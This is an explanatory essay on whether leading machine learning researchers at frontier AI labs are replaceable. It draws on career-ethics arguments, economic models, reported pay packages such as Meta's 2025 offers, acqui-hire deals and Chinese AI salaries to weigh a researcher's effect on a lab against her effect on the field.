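# How Replaceable Are Leading Machine Learning Researchers at Frontier AI Labs?

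## What does it mean to say that a researcher is replaceable?

Frontier labs are companies that train some of the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They compete for a small number of machine learning researchers, some of whom think the work may be dangerous. Suppose a researcher with this worry has an offer from a frontier lab and is inclined to turn it down. A friend tells her that refusing would change little except her own salary, because the lab would offer the job to the next person on its list and release the same model in the same month.

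The friend is making the replaceability claim: if a person declines a job, someone else will do it about as well, so declining changes little. Geoffrey Hinton, who pioneered some of the methods behind current AI systems, made a version of this claim about his own career. Fortune (2023) reported that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have."

The claim has a longer history in the ethics of career choice, where the standard example is a surgeon. *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), a post from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. Her choice of career saved fewer than 100 people, because another surgeon would probably have taken the post and operated on the same patients if she had done something else. In *Replaceability*, the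 blogger jefftk (2012) roughly estimated that a surgeon who performs two life-saving operations a week over a 45-year career saves about 4,000 lives. If a better than average surgeon saves 4,400 people and her replacement would have saved 4,000, her decision to become a surgeon saves 400. If she is worse than her replacement and saves 3,600, 400 fewer people are saved because of her decision.

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2013) states the general rule that the difference a person makes in a job is the value of her work minus the value of what her replacement would have done. In his example, a charity worker saves ten lives a week and her replacement would save nine, so she makes a difference of one life a week.

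For a frontier lab, the replacement is the next-best candidate, the person it would hire if its first choice declined. The quality gap is the difference between what the two would achieve in the job. In MacAskill's charity worker example, the gap is one life in ten. The replaceability claim is true of a job when the gap is small compared with what the first choice would achieve, but the gap need not be small. 80,000 Hours, which had done much to popularise the argument, apologised in the 2015 post for having sometimes presented it too simply. People had used it to treat the good or harm of a job as roughly nil, when they could conclude only that it was smaller than it appeared, and it might still be large.

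MacAskill also applies the argument to jobs that people think harmful, such as engineering for a petrochemical company. He relies on the fact that more people want these lucrative jobs than can get them. *The replaceability effect*, an early 80,000 Hours post about investment banking, relies on the same fact and adds that the choice among the top applicants is probably close to random. But several labs want the researcher with the offer, so employers are also competing for her. She may still be easy to replace, but we can't infer it from a surplus of applicants, which is what made the claim so plausible for bankers.

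### Seat, lab and field

The friend treated three predictions as one: that someone will fill the researcher's position, that the lab will achieve as much as it would have with her, and that AI research as a whole will advance as fast.

Suppose Lab X wants Anna, who works at a university, to direct its next large training run. She declines, and X hires Ben, who is just as good, away from Lab Y. X loses nothing, but if Y can only find a weaker replacement for Ben, the field has less talent at work than if Anna had said yes. Suppose instead that Anna declines X because she prefers Y. X may end up with a weaker director or none, but the field has the same people either way.

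Even the prediction that someone else would fill the job is less certain than it sounds, because, as 80,000 Hours points out, an employer may find nobody suitable at the same salary. A modest chance of this changes the estimate of a worker's impact a good deal. If MacAskill's charity had a one-in-five chance of finding no replacement, its expected output without the first-choice worker would fall from 9 lives saved a week to 7.2, and the difference she makes would rise from 1 to 2.8.

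Some employers have no fixed number of positions. In *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, Ben Kuhn describes firms that hire everyone who meets a certain standard, such as the trading firm Jane Street. When a good candidate turns such a firm down, it ends up with one person fewer, because it was already going to hire the next candidate who met the standard. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, objected in the comments that if people leave a sector, its firms will find it worthwhile to lower their standards, and the additional hires will offset part of the loss. These points can both be true over different periods, since a firm can be short of a person this year and still adjust its standard over the next few.

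*Correction: the last sentence above came out garbled. It should read: "The two points concern different horizons, since a firm can be short of a person this year and still adjust its standard over the next few."*

*What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (80,000 Hours, 2014) comes closest to a formal answer for the field as a whole. When one more person is willing to do a job, the wage falls very slightly, so some employers hire more and some workers leave for other work. If e_d measures how strongly hiring responds to pay and e_s how strongly the supply of workers does, the newcomer adds e_d / (e_d + e_s) jobs, and someone who refuses the work removes the same fraction of a job. This fraction is always between zero and one, and is exactly half when the two responses are equal.

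The model assumes many firms and many workers of similar skill. For highly specialised work, 80,000 Hours does not apply it and puts the figure close to one, because an employer who cannot find enough suitable people has no replacement available. Frontier AI labs look more like that case, since a few labs compete for a few researchers. Still, the figure is a measure of jobs, and a field can lose a person without losing much progress if another group was about to make the same discovery. In his remark, Hinton meant that the ideas would have come anyway, whoever held his post. The useful measure here is lead time, which is how much earlier an advance arrives because a particular person or lab made it.

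When a lab hires a replacement from a rival, the rival then has a vacancy to fill, and so on down a vacancy chain. This is why Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, rejected the simple comparison between a person and her immediate replacement.

### One refusal and many

Suppose a lab ranks its candidates for a job, and each would achieve less than the one above by 3% of what the top candidate would achieve. The lab loses 3% if the top candidate declines and 30% if the top ten do, yet each of the ten could truthfully have said that her own refusal would make very little difference to the lab. If researchers refused at all the labs at once, the labs would also lose their easiest remedy, which is to hire from a competitor.

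80,000 Hours acknowledged in its post on banking that if everyone assumes someone else will do the dirty work, people can end up with an outcome they would all have agreed to avoid. The 2014 economics post adds that employers may ignore one missing worker and react only when shortages pile up, but if a thousand missing workers have an effect, each has on average a thousandth of it. Most refusals to take a job then change nothing and an occasional one changes a lot, so someone who can't tell which kind hers is should count the average effect.

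### What the researchers do

Much of the work at a frontier lab would be familiar to any software engineer. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), an attempt by the research organisation Epoch AI to list the tasks, includes more than sixty in six categories. People write code for experiments, watch training runs for faults and correct them, and keep large clusters of chips working and in use. Others decide whether a training method that worked at small scale deserves a much larger trial. Researchers interviewed for Owen's *Automation of AI R&D* (2024) thought engineering tasks would be easier to automate than generating ideas.

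Compute, the computing power available for experiments and training models, limits this work because a lab always has more ideas than it can test at scale. Research taste is skill in choosing which experiments to run and interpreting their results. It matters because a badly chosen experiment uses compute that could have gone to a better one. Some researchers also attempt what Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) calls "yolo runs", in which they make many ambitious changes at once and rely on intuition where most people would test each change separately.

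Epoch AI illustrates research taste with a lab that can run ten large experiments at a time. An outstanding researcher gets insights from three of them, and a very good one from two. If the lab replaces the outstanding researcher with a very good one, it still uses all its compute but gets a third fewer insights. Hiring more very good researchers helps little, because they arrive at the same two. The numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends on the assumption that very good researchers have the same hunches. If their hunches differed, a group of them could find the third insight as well.

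Researchers disagree about how much abundant AI labour could improve experiments. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, a set of interviews, some expected that AI labour could help considerably by removing subtle bugs and stopping failed runs early. Others expected only a small effect.

Leading researchers are the few people several frontier labs would compete to hire because they have directed major training runs or produced widely adopted methods. Epoch AI notes that one may be good at coordinating many chips and another at inventing algorithms, so a lab could have an excellent substitute for one and none for the other. Many also manage teams. Good engineers outside this group may be highly replaceable, but we can't infer from that how replaceable leading researchers are.

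The size of the quality gap depends on how ability is spread among the candidates. In the title of a 2019 post on how replaceable top candidates are in large hiring rounds, 80,000 Hours wrote that the answer "flips" depending on this distribution. If the best three candidates would produce 100, 99 and 98 units of useful work, a lab loses only 1% of that work when its first choice declines and it hires the second. If they would produce 100, 70 and 50, it loses 30%.

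### What could count as evidence

The evidence on replaceability is indirect because nobody can observe the same lab with and without a particular researcher. Epoch AI also knows of no good way to quantify researcher quality. Existing tests use small, isolated tasks, unlike a project with millions of lines of code and no clear measure of success.

The easiest evidence to find is what employers pay for researchers. An employer that pays far more for one researcher than for another presumably expects more from that person, but it may be paying partly for knowledge of a rival's experiments, and it may be mistaken. At best, the price reflects a researcher's value to one lab, which can be high even if the field would advance just as fast without her.

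Records of who discovered what, and when, are evidence of how replaceable a researcher is to the field. If separate groups reached the same method within months of each other, the first group's lead was short. Departures are closer to an experiment, because one can compare a lab's work before and after someone leaves. But people often leave for reasons connected with how the lab is doing, and a researcher who moves to a competitor takes her skill with her, so her departure may hurt the lab without hurting the field.

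Models of research output relate progress to the number of researchers, their ability and the compute they have. They can address a case with no historical example, in which many of the best people refuse at once. Their results depend heavily on how far the modeller assumes extra compute or extra people can make up for missing talent. The same assumption determined the result in Epoch AI's example of the ten experiments.

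## What have AI companies paid to hire leading researchers?

*Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* quotes a New York Times estimate that DeepMind's staff cost about $345,000 each when Google bought the London lab in 2014. By 2017, top pay in the field had reached $500,000, and around 2023, packages for the most senior software engineers passed $700,000. Around 2025, journalists reported offers of more than $100 million to individual researchers.

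Almost every pay figure for a named researcher comes from a press report that the employer has not confirmed. These reports often rely on unnamed sources, and rivals or recipients dispute some of the figures. Readers can check figures in stock-market filings and company accounts, but those cover executives or give an average for all staff.

### Meta's offers in 2025

In 2025 Meta was behind OpenAI and Google in AI, and its Llama 4 model had a tepid reception. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, began recruiting for a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and met candidates at his homes. On 12 June, Fortune (2025) quoted the investor Deedy Das, who claimed that Zuckerberg was offering people at big labs more than $10 million a year in cash and that several had still chosen OpenAI or Anthropic.

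Within days, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a figure ten times as high. He said on his brother's podcast that Meta had offered "a lot of people on our team" signing bonuses of $100 million, and more than that in yearly pay. He also said none of OpenAI's best people had accepted.

Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told staff at an internal meeting on 26 June that Altman was "being dishonest" (Shibu, 2025, *Meta’s Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is ‘Being Dishonest’*). He conceded that Meta had made some very high offers, but said that they went only to a small group of leaders (The Decoder, 2025, *Meta CTO confirms massive offers for top AI executives*). He also denied that the money was a signing bonus, saying "It's all these different things" (*Meta is offering multi-million pay for AI researchers*). On the same day Lucas Beyer, who was leaving OpenAI's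 Zurich office for Meta with two colleagues, called the claim that they were getting $100 million "fake news" (Fortune, 2025, *Former OpenAI researcher Lucas Beyer pours cold water on $100 million Meta*).

WIRED then reported offers of up to $300 million over four years, with more than $100 million in total pay for the first year, and Axios repeated these figures in *Behind the Curtain*. According to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, WIRED also reported that Bosworth had told employees that some new hires had been offered $100 million in total compensation.

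So the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Meta denies paying many people $100 million on arrival, and nobody has produced evidence that it did, but it does not deny that a few people could earn that much in total. Both men also had reasons to slant their accounts. Altman was trying to keep his staff, and it suited him to describe those who left as mercenaries. Bosworth was speaking to Meta employees who might have wanted the same money.

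Later reports included pay figures for named recruits. Fortune (2025) repeated a Bloomberg report about Ruoming Pang, who had run Apple's work on AI models. Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025) listed Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old who had left his doctoral university for an AI lab in Seattle. Mealha's *Million-dollar salaries, billion-dollar stakes* described alleged leaks about Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, whom Zuckerberg hired to lead the new group.

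| Recipient | Amount | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| "A lot of" OpenAI staff | Signing bonuses of $100 million | Disputed: Altman's claim, which Bosworth denies |
| Beyer and two colleagues | $100 million each | Disputed: Beyer denies it |
| Meta's top-tier recruits | Up to $300 million over four years, over $100 million of it in the first | Reported from unnamed sources; Bosworth concedes a few very high offers |
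| Matt Deitke | $250 million over four years, up to $100 million of it in the first | Reported by the New York Times, unconfirmed |
| Ruoming Pang | $200 million over several years | Reported by Bloomberg, unconfirmed |
| Alexandr Wang | $1 million salary, bonuses of several million, $100–150 million in stock over five years | Alleged leak, unverified |

These packages are exceptional even for Meta's recruits. Axios' *Wizards, not workers, win AI's talent lottery* cites a New York Times report that the more typical offer to an elite researcher is in the tens of millions of dollars. The largest reported package, worth up to $1.5 billion over at least six years, was offered to Andrew Tulloch of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, who at first turned it down.

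A package of $300 million over four years averages $75 million a year. The average chief executive in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, earned $22.8 million in 2025, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei made $18 million in 2025*. Comparing pay alone overstates researchers' wealth relative to that of founders, who draw modest pay but own large parts of their companies. Each of Anthropic's seven founders plans to sell about $250 million of shares when the company lists on the stock market.

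### How a package is built

A headline pay figure combines payments that a researcher receives at different times and on different conditions, and salary is usually a small part of the total. Anthropic filed a prospectus for its stock-market listing on 26 October 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, earned $17.96 million in 2025, of which only $654,167 was salary.

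Most of the rest is stock. A restricted stock unit is a promise to give an employee a share once they meet certain conditions. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, so it is worth using only while the share price is higher. Either kind "vests" when the employee meets the conditions and can keep it. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, received 14 million options at $1.30 a share when he joined in 2024. A quarter vested after a year and the rest vest monthly over the following three years, so he would have lost most of them if he had left early. Amodei's stock units vest quarterly, but only if the listing also goes ahead. At other companies, senior people's grants can depend on performance targets as well as length of service.

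The value of a stock grant depends heavily on when it is measured. Anthropic recorded the 1,717,000 stock units it gave Amodei in June 2025 as pay of $9.26 million. At the end of that year, they were worth $30.3 million. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* assumes a listing price of $74 a share, which would make them worth about $127 million. A journalist could truthfully report any of these figures, and reports on researchers' pay rarely make clear which kind they use.

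Press accounts also conflict on how soon Meta's recruits get their stock. Fortune wrote that it often vests immediately, while Axios described a complex payout over time. Stock that vests immediately is close to cash, because a recruit can sell Meta's publicly traded shares and leave. If the stock vests over four years, a recruit gets the full $300 million only by staying all four, and gets less if Meta's share price falls.

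Some of the money replaces stock the recruit gives up. Researchers who leave a lab normally forfeit their unvested stock, and Meta's offers included compensation for this. Suppose a researcher with $40 million of unvested stock accepts $100 million to move to Meta. She is at most $60 million better off, and less if her old lab would have given her more stock. Meta still pays $100 million, but part of that reflects how much her old lab's valuation had risen.

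### What other staff at the labs earn

OpenAI's stock pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across roughly 4,000 employees, according to Wall Street Journal figures in Fortune (2026) that came from financial data OpenAI had shown to investors. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee*, that average is about 34 times what large technology companies typically paid before they went public, and OpenAI's total stock pay equaled 46% of its revenue, compared with 15% at Google. A researcher with a Meta package of $300 million over four years would get about 50 times as much each year as the average OpenAI employee gets in stock.

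OpenAI's British subsidiary has to publish accounts, so its figures are confirmed. It paid its 110 staff £87 million in 2025 and recorded another £168 million for their stock. With pensions and benefits, that comes to about £2.3 million a person, 109% more than the year before, according to Xataka's *OpenAI ha tenido que hacer públicos sus salarios de Reino Unido*. Dagens PS pointed out in *OpenAI-anställda får 30 miljoner var* that the stock figure is an accounting cost, not money employees have received. OpenAI is not yet listed, so staff can normally sell their stock only at special sales to investors. At one in October 2025, current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of stock. The London office also employs people in sales and marketing, who presumably earn much less than the average, while its researchers presumably earn more.

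Zuckerberg's recruiting, to which Xataka attributes the increase, can explain only part of it, because OpenAI's total stock pay had already risen more than fivefold in 2024 (Muppidi, *OpenAI’s Stock Compensation Reflect Steep Costs of Talent Wars*). OpenAI did respond to Meta's campaign. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, told staff in a memo that he felt "as if someone has broken into our home" and promised to revise their pay (Kopytoff, 2025, *The first big winners in the race to create AI superintelligence*). In August 2025 OpenAI gave some research and engineering staff one-time bonuses, in some cases worth several million dollars, according to CTech. It also let new employees' stock options vest sooner. The bonuses went to people who stayed, so Meta's offers also raised pay for people it did not hire.

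Anthropic's British staff cost almost £560,000 each in 2024, according to a calculation in City AM's *Anthropic*. The company has grown since then, so that figure is a poor guide to its employees' current wealth. Anthropic's outstanding options were worth $98.2 billion on 30 June 2026, and about half of that had already vested, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. The prospectus does not break down this total by person, but people who joined early, when option prices were low, probably hold a large share.

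The $23.7 billion that Anthropic still has to record as the cost of restricted stock units is a better guide to more recent pay. That is about $4.5 million for each of the 5,300 people it employed in September 2026, to be recorded over an average of about two years. This is only a rough estimate, since the company does not divide its stock equally among employees and was hiring quickly. But it means that an offer of a few million dollars a year, which would have been extraordinary in 2023, may now be unremarkable for a researcher at a leading lab.

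In 2026 Anthropic also attracted some of the field's best-known people, including Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work at Google DeepMind on predicting protein structures. Amodei has warned employees that more and more recruits are coming for the money rather than the mission, according to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026).

### Deals for whole teams

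Companies have also hired researchers through deals with their employers. In an acqui-hire, the buyer mainly wants a company's staff, although the contract may be for a technology licence or a minority stake. Part of the price pays for that technology or stake, and much of it can go to investors, so dividing the price by the number of leading researchers who moved overstates what the buyer paid for them.

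**Microsoft and Inflection.** In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the roughly 70 staff of the chatbot company Inflection AI, including two of its three founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, of which about $620 million was for a non-exclusive licence to its models and the rest was for its agreement not to sue over the hiring. Inflection used the money to compensate its investors and continued as a smaller business. Even if the licence was worthless to Microsoft, it paid only about $9 million for each of the 70 staff.

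Britain's Competition and Markets Authority investigated Microsoft's deal and decided in September 2024 that hiring a team together with its know-how could count as a merger. But it cleared the deal because it did not expect it to harm competition. The Wall Street Journal reported that the US Federal Trade Commission was also examining whether Microsoft had arranged the deal to avoid a merger review.

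**Amazon and Adept.** Three months later Amazon hired David Luan, the chief executive of Adept, along with several of his co-founders and other employees. Adept was developing AI agents that could operate ordinary software. Amazon took a non-exclusive licence to Adept's agent technology, models and some of its data, for about $330 million, according to the New York Times. Reuters reported that the Federal Trade Commission had informally asked Amazon for information about the deal.

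**Google and Character.AI.** Google's August 2024 deal with Character.AI comes closest to a large payment for one researcher. Noam Shazeer helped invent the transformer, the design behind current language models, while at Google, then left to found the chatbot company Character.AI with Daniel De Freitas. Google paid about $2.7 billion, according to the Wall Street Journal, and both founders returned with about 30 of the company's 130 staff. The payment covered a non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's models and a buyout of its investors, and the company kept its product. Shazeer was a large shareholder and reportedly received several hundred million dollars, more than any package in the table above. Bloomberg reported in May 2025 that the US Justice Department was examining whether Google had structured the agreement to avoid a merger review. By August 2026 Shazeer had left Google again,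 新智元 reported.

**Google and Windsurf.** In July 2025 Google agreed to pay about $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the technology of Windsurf, which made an AI tool for programmers, and hired about 40 of its people, including its chief executive, Varun Mohan, and its co-founder Douglas Chen. TechCrunch reported that about half of the money went to investors and the other half to pay packages for the people who moved, with a large share for the two founders. The pay packages would average about $30 million a person. Google did not buy the company itself, and Cognition, a rival start-up, bought what was left of it within days.

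**Meta and Scale AI.** This was the largest of these deals, and the one in which the buyer got the most besides people. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for non-voting shares amounting to 49% of Scale AI, which valued the company at $29 billion, and Wang moved to Meta with members of his team. Scale is a working business that labels data and tests models for other companies. It claimed to serve every leading developer of language models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and had contracts with the US military (Fortune, 2025). The stock in Wang's alleged pay package comes to about 1% of what Meta paid for its stake, although as a founder he also owned shares in Scale. He had made his name by building a company rather than through research, so the deal is weak evidence of what a leading researcher costs. Because the shares carry no votes, Meta did not have to notify US competition authorities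 in advance, as it would have for an ordinary purchase of this size.

Smaller deals get less attention. In August 2025 Anthropic hired the three founders of Humanloop, a London start-up, and most of their team, City AM reported.

### Chinese pay in 2026

Chinese companies pay their top hires less than Meta offered, but pay has risen at every level. The fullest account is 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a 2026 article based on interviews with recruiters and employees, most of them anonymous. The dollar amounts below assume about 7.2 yuan to the dollar.

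| Group | Yearly package | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Top researchers | Over 100 million yuan ($14 million) | A few at each company |
| Well-known specialists | Over 10 million yuan ($1.4 million) | About 10 to 20 at each large company |
| Most sought-after new graduates | 5 million yuan ($700,000) or more | A few dozen at each company |
| Other researchers on AI models | 2–3 million yuan ($280,000–$420,000) | The largest group |

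Doctoral interns in the most important areas can earn 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a day, while two years earlier the average was 10,000 yuan a month. The minimum pay an ordinary researcher would accept doubled in a year, from about 1 million yuan to 2 million. One recruiter estimated that only 200 people in China could lead a large training run.

Few reports of top pay name the researcher, and those that do are unconfirmed. Guo Daya, a main author of DeepSeek's R1 model, joined ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, for a rumoured package of nearly 100 million yuan, according to *年薪千万不如估值百亿，AI大神“看不上”大厂* (万, 2026). Luo Fuli, a core contributor to an earlier DeepSeek model, went to the phone maker Xiaomi for a salary of about 10 million yuan.

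Later figures are lower. Recruiters told the Chinese outlet Tech Planet that specialists with three to five years' experience at ByteDance, DeepSeek or Moonshot AI routinely earned 10 million yuan or more in cash and stock. They said an offer below 20 million was no longer competitive for senior DeepSeek researchers. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026), published in December, puts pay for elite specialists at 20 million yuan, about $2.8 million. Both accounts could be right if only a handful of people earn 100 million, but neither is based on published pay.

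The packages are structured much like American ones. A doctoral candidate who joined ByteDance for 6 million yuan said the package combined cash, a bonus, ByteDance options and a separate stock for employees in its AI business. ByteDance has set a price for that stock and offers to buy it back, so employees can sell it without waiting for a listing. Some companies pay recruits a signing bonus of three months' salary if they start within a week, two months' salary if they start within two weeks, and nothing if they start after three weeks.

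Chinese labs are also recruiting in California. ByteDance's model team tries to beat researchers' offers from OpenAI and Anthropic by 50%, according to an unnamed person in a Rest of World report that appears in 世界新聞網's *這些行業年薪百萬不少見 中國公司更開「高50%」搶人才*. Such offers would be well above usual Chinese pay. MiniMax, a Chinese lab listed in Hong Kong, spent an average of about $203,000 per employee in 2025, according to its published accounts, while OpenAI advertises base salaries of $250,000 to $445,000 before stock.

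Employers in both countries also compete with investors for researchers. Lin Junyang, who led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, left in March 2026 and within months had raised several hundred million dollars for a start-up. Investors valued it at $2 billion, 万 wrote, although it had no product and had not announced a name.

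## Does high pay show that leading researchers are hard to replace?

Meta's offers seem to refute the claim that leading researchers are replaceable. A lab would have no reason to offer one researcher $100 million if it could get the same work from someone who costs $1 million a year. Companies do waste money, but several labs have bid for the same few people, and the labs know more about those people's work than outsiders do. They evidently don't think cheaper staff would do as well.

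High pay alone doesn't show that a researcher is hard to replace, because a lab may be able to hire someone equally good who is just as expensive. Suppose Anna and Ben are equally good, three labs each want to hire one of them, and every other candidate is clearly worse. With three labs competing for two people, the pay of both will rise. But if Anna declines $100 million from Lab X, the lab can offer Ben the same money and get the same work.

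More often, the next-best candidate will be cheaper but worse. Someone deciding whether to take the job needs to know how much worse, and she can't judge that well from her pay.

### The superstar effect

In 1981 the economist Sherwin Rosen explained how small differences in ability can produce large differences in pay, which is known as the superstar effect. Epoch AI used it to explain pay at frontier labs in a May 2026 essay. It estimated that an AI postdoc earns around $50,000 a year and a superstar researcher over $30 million, more than ten times what most colleagues at the same lab earn. These estimates are rough, and the $30 million figure relies on news reports. Epoch AI argues that we should expect a big difference in pay even if the superstar is only slightly better than her colleagues, so the gap doesn't show that she is ten times as productive.

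The effect depends on two conditions. One is that a single person's work can reach a very large market. A plumber can repair only one sink at a time, so if customers would pay an extra $10 for slightly better work, a slightly better plumber earns an extra $10 per repair. If filmgoers would each pay an extra ten cents to see a slightly better actor, an audience of 100 million makes the difference worth $10 million.

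American labour statistics in the essay fit this pattern. An actor at the 90th percentile earns 4.2 times as much as the median actor, while for truck drivers the ratio is only 1.4. But the statistics don't measure how much better the highest-paid actors are, so they would also fit if acting talent varied enormously.

The other condition is that a larger amount of worse work can't easily replace better work. For someone who prefers Taylor Swift to Ed Sheeran, two Sheeran concerts don't replace one of hers. If they did, nobody would pay more for her concert than for two of his. Epoch AI estimates that Swift earned $60–70 million from Spotify in 2025, while Sheeran and three other very popular acts earned roughly $5–25 million each. Few people would say she is several times better than each of them.

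AI research seems to meet both conditions. ChatGPT serves almost a billion users with the same few models, so one researcher's improvement can reach every user at once. And because compute is scarce, labs can't make up for poor choices of experiment by hiring more people to choose. In Epoch AI's example of the ten experiments, the outstanding researcher gets three insights, while very good researchers get the same two, however many the lab hires. If the third insight is worth $100 million to the lab, it can afford to pay the outstanding researcher $100 million more, although she is only one and a half times as productive.

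The first condition is more likely to hold than the second. A lab with abundant compute could let its very good researchers test all their hunches and find the third insight by trial and error. The value of an outstanding researcher also depends on how many the lab already has. Epoch AI cites a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty that compares research to picking apples. In the model, researchers search the same set of ideas independently, and each finds new ones at a rate proportional to how many are left. If there are 100 ideas to find and each researcher finds half of the remaining ideas, the first finds 50, the second 25 and the third 12 or 13. A lab that already employs several equally good researchers would lose little if another turned down its offer.

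Epoch AI notes that these assumptions are debatable, because researchers can divide up the work and don't all think alike. But if the model is roughly right, very high pay is a sign that labs have few such people, and some labs could do without the same person more easily than others.

The differences in ability may still be large. The essay also points out that a good researcher may need many skills whose effects multiply. Someone who is 30% better than a colleague at each of four such skills would be almost three times as productive. The superstar effect means only that we can't tell from pay whether she is three times as productive or only 3% more productive.

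### What a 1% difference is worth

An illustrative calculation shows how small the difference could be. Suppose a lab spends $10 billion a year on compute, and one researcher would make that compute 1% more productive than the next-best candidate would. Hiring her is then worth as much to the lab as buying another $100 million of compute:

1% × $10 billion = $100 million a year.

The lab can rationally pay the researcher up to $100 million a year more than it would pay the next-best candidate. If it had to pay the full $100 million extra, it would do equally well to hire the next-best candidate and spend the savings on chips.

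The same calculation also gives the smallest quality gap that would justify a given premium. If a lab pays a premium P for its first choice and spends B on compute, the gap must be at least P / B for the premium to be worth paying. For a premium of $100 million, that is 10% at a lab that spends $1 billion on compute, 1% at one that spends $10 billion, and 0.2% at one that spends $50 billion. This is a minimum because a lab only has to offer a researcher enough to stop her from going elsewhere, which may be less than she is worth to it. A researcher who accepts less because she likes a lab's mission may be just as hard to replace as one who holds out for more.

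The calculation makes two assumptions that bias it in opposite directions. The first is that the researcher improves the use of all the lab's compute. Someone whose decisions affect only a tenth of it would have to improve that part by 10% to justify the same pay. The second is that compute is worth what the lab paid for it. If labs expect to earn more from their research than it costs, as they presumably do, a smaller improvement would justify the premium.

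$100 million is small compared with actual budgets. Alphabet, Google's parent company, expects capital spending of $180–190 billion in 2026, according to Financial Express' *Why Google lost $270 bn in a day* (2026). Much of that pays for data centres that serve customers. But if a tenth of the total went to research, a researcher who improved the use of that compute by just over half a percent would be worth an extra $100 million.

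Growing budgets can also explain why pay has risen so fast, even if leading researchers have become no harder to replace. If spending on compute doubles and the quality gap stays the same, the most a lab can rationally pay for that gap also doubles.

High pay therefore suggests that the quality gap is above zero, but not that it is large. In the calculation, the lab would still get about 99% as much from its compute if the researcher declined the job, so her friend would be right that someone else would do it about as well. Her decision would still be worth $100 million a year to the lab.

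Epoch AI applies the same reasoning to AI systems that might do research themselves. If superstars earned 100 times as much because they were 100 times better, an AI system that simulated one of them might speed up research far more than one that simulated an average researcher. The advantage would be smaller if the superstar effect explains much of the pay gap.

### What else a lab may be paying for

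The calculation so far counts the whole premium as payment for better research, but a lab may have other reasons to pay it. Some of the money in Meta's packages, for example, replaced stock that recruits gave up when they left their old employers.

Epoch AI mentions that high pay may partly reflect trade secrets, such as the results of expensive experiments that competitors haven't run. Suppose a lab has spent $200 million on a training run that failed. A recruit who knows why it failed could save her new employer from the same mistake, even if she is an average researcher. Her new employer could have learned the reason from any of her colleagues on the project. The information loses value as other labs run similar experiments. A large offer to someone from a university is better evidence of skill, because secrets can explain little of it.

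Many leading researchers also manage teams. Noam Brown, one of Epoch AI's examples of a superstar, recently described himself as a "manager at OpenAI." A good manager makes a whole team more productive, and the lab loses that added productivity if she declines the job. But management and research taste are different skills, and a lab that can't find one person with both could divide the job between two people.

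A famous recruit may attract others. According to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026), one or two key hires can lead to more hiring, and a major departure can lead to more departures. If five good researchers join a lab to work with a sixth, the lab may reasonably pay the sixth more for attracting them. The field gains much less than the lab, because most of the five would probably have done similar work elsewhere.

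A lab could also profit from a researcher's reputation, as well as her work, because famous recruits can impress investors. When Noam Shazeer, who helped invent the transformer, announced in June 2026 that he was leaving Google for OpenAI, the television stock commentator Jim Cramer called it "a coup" and took it as a sign that OpenAI was "still completely on its game" (Ehsan, 2026, *Jim Cramer Calls Noam Shazeer’s Jump to OpenAI a ‘Coup’*). OpenAI had recently filed confidential papers for a stock-market listing, according to Raghunath (2026), in *Google VP of Engineering Noam Shazeer Resigns From Tech Giant*. If a company is about to list at $1 trillion and a famous recruit raises its value by 0.1%, the recruit adds $1 billion for shareholders before doing any research there. There is no evidence here that OpenAI hired Shazeer for this reason.

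The labs may also misjudge how much researcher quality matters, as Epoch AI acknowledges. Competitive bidding makes it more likely that the winner has overpaid. Suppose five labs estimate what a researcher would be worth to them, and their estimates are right on average but vary widely. The lab with the highest estimate will tend to win, and its estimate is probably too high. Economists call this the winner's curse. A careful bidder allows for it by offering less than its own estimate, but a lab afraid of falling behind may not.

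It is hard to tell, even afterwards, whether a lab overpaid for a researcher. Google brought Shazeer back in 2024 in a deal that cost about $2.7 billion, and he left again within two years. Raghunath credits him as a key figure in the improvement that let Google's Gemini models close the gap with ChatGPT, but to judge the price, we would have to know how good Gemini would have been without him.

### Value to a lab and effect on the field

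Even if a lab has judged correctly what a researcher is worth to it, her effect on the field may be much smaller. In one of Epoch AI's examples of the superstar effect, Usain Bolt won the 100 metres at the 2012 Olympics by 0.12 seconds. That margin was worth a lot of money to Bolt and his sponsors, but without him the winning time would have been only a little over 1% slower.

Many people describe frontier labs as racing to automate a large share of human work. Epoch AI estimates that winning could be worth tens of trillions of dollars a year, so a lab may be willing to pay a great deal to improve its chances slightly.

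Suppose Labs X and Y each have a 50% chance of winning a prize worth $100 billion, and a researcher would raise the chances of whichever lab she joins by one percentage point. If she would otherwise stay at a university, Lab X gains $1 billion on average by hiring her, and Lab Y loses the same amount. Together, the labs gain nothing, because one of them would have won the prize anyway. She speeds up the field only by as much as she brings forward the date when one of them wins, which might be a few days.

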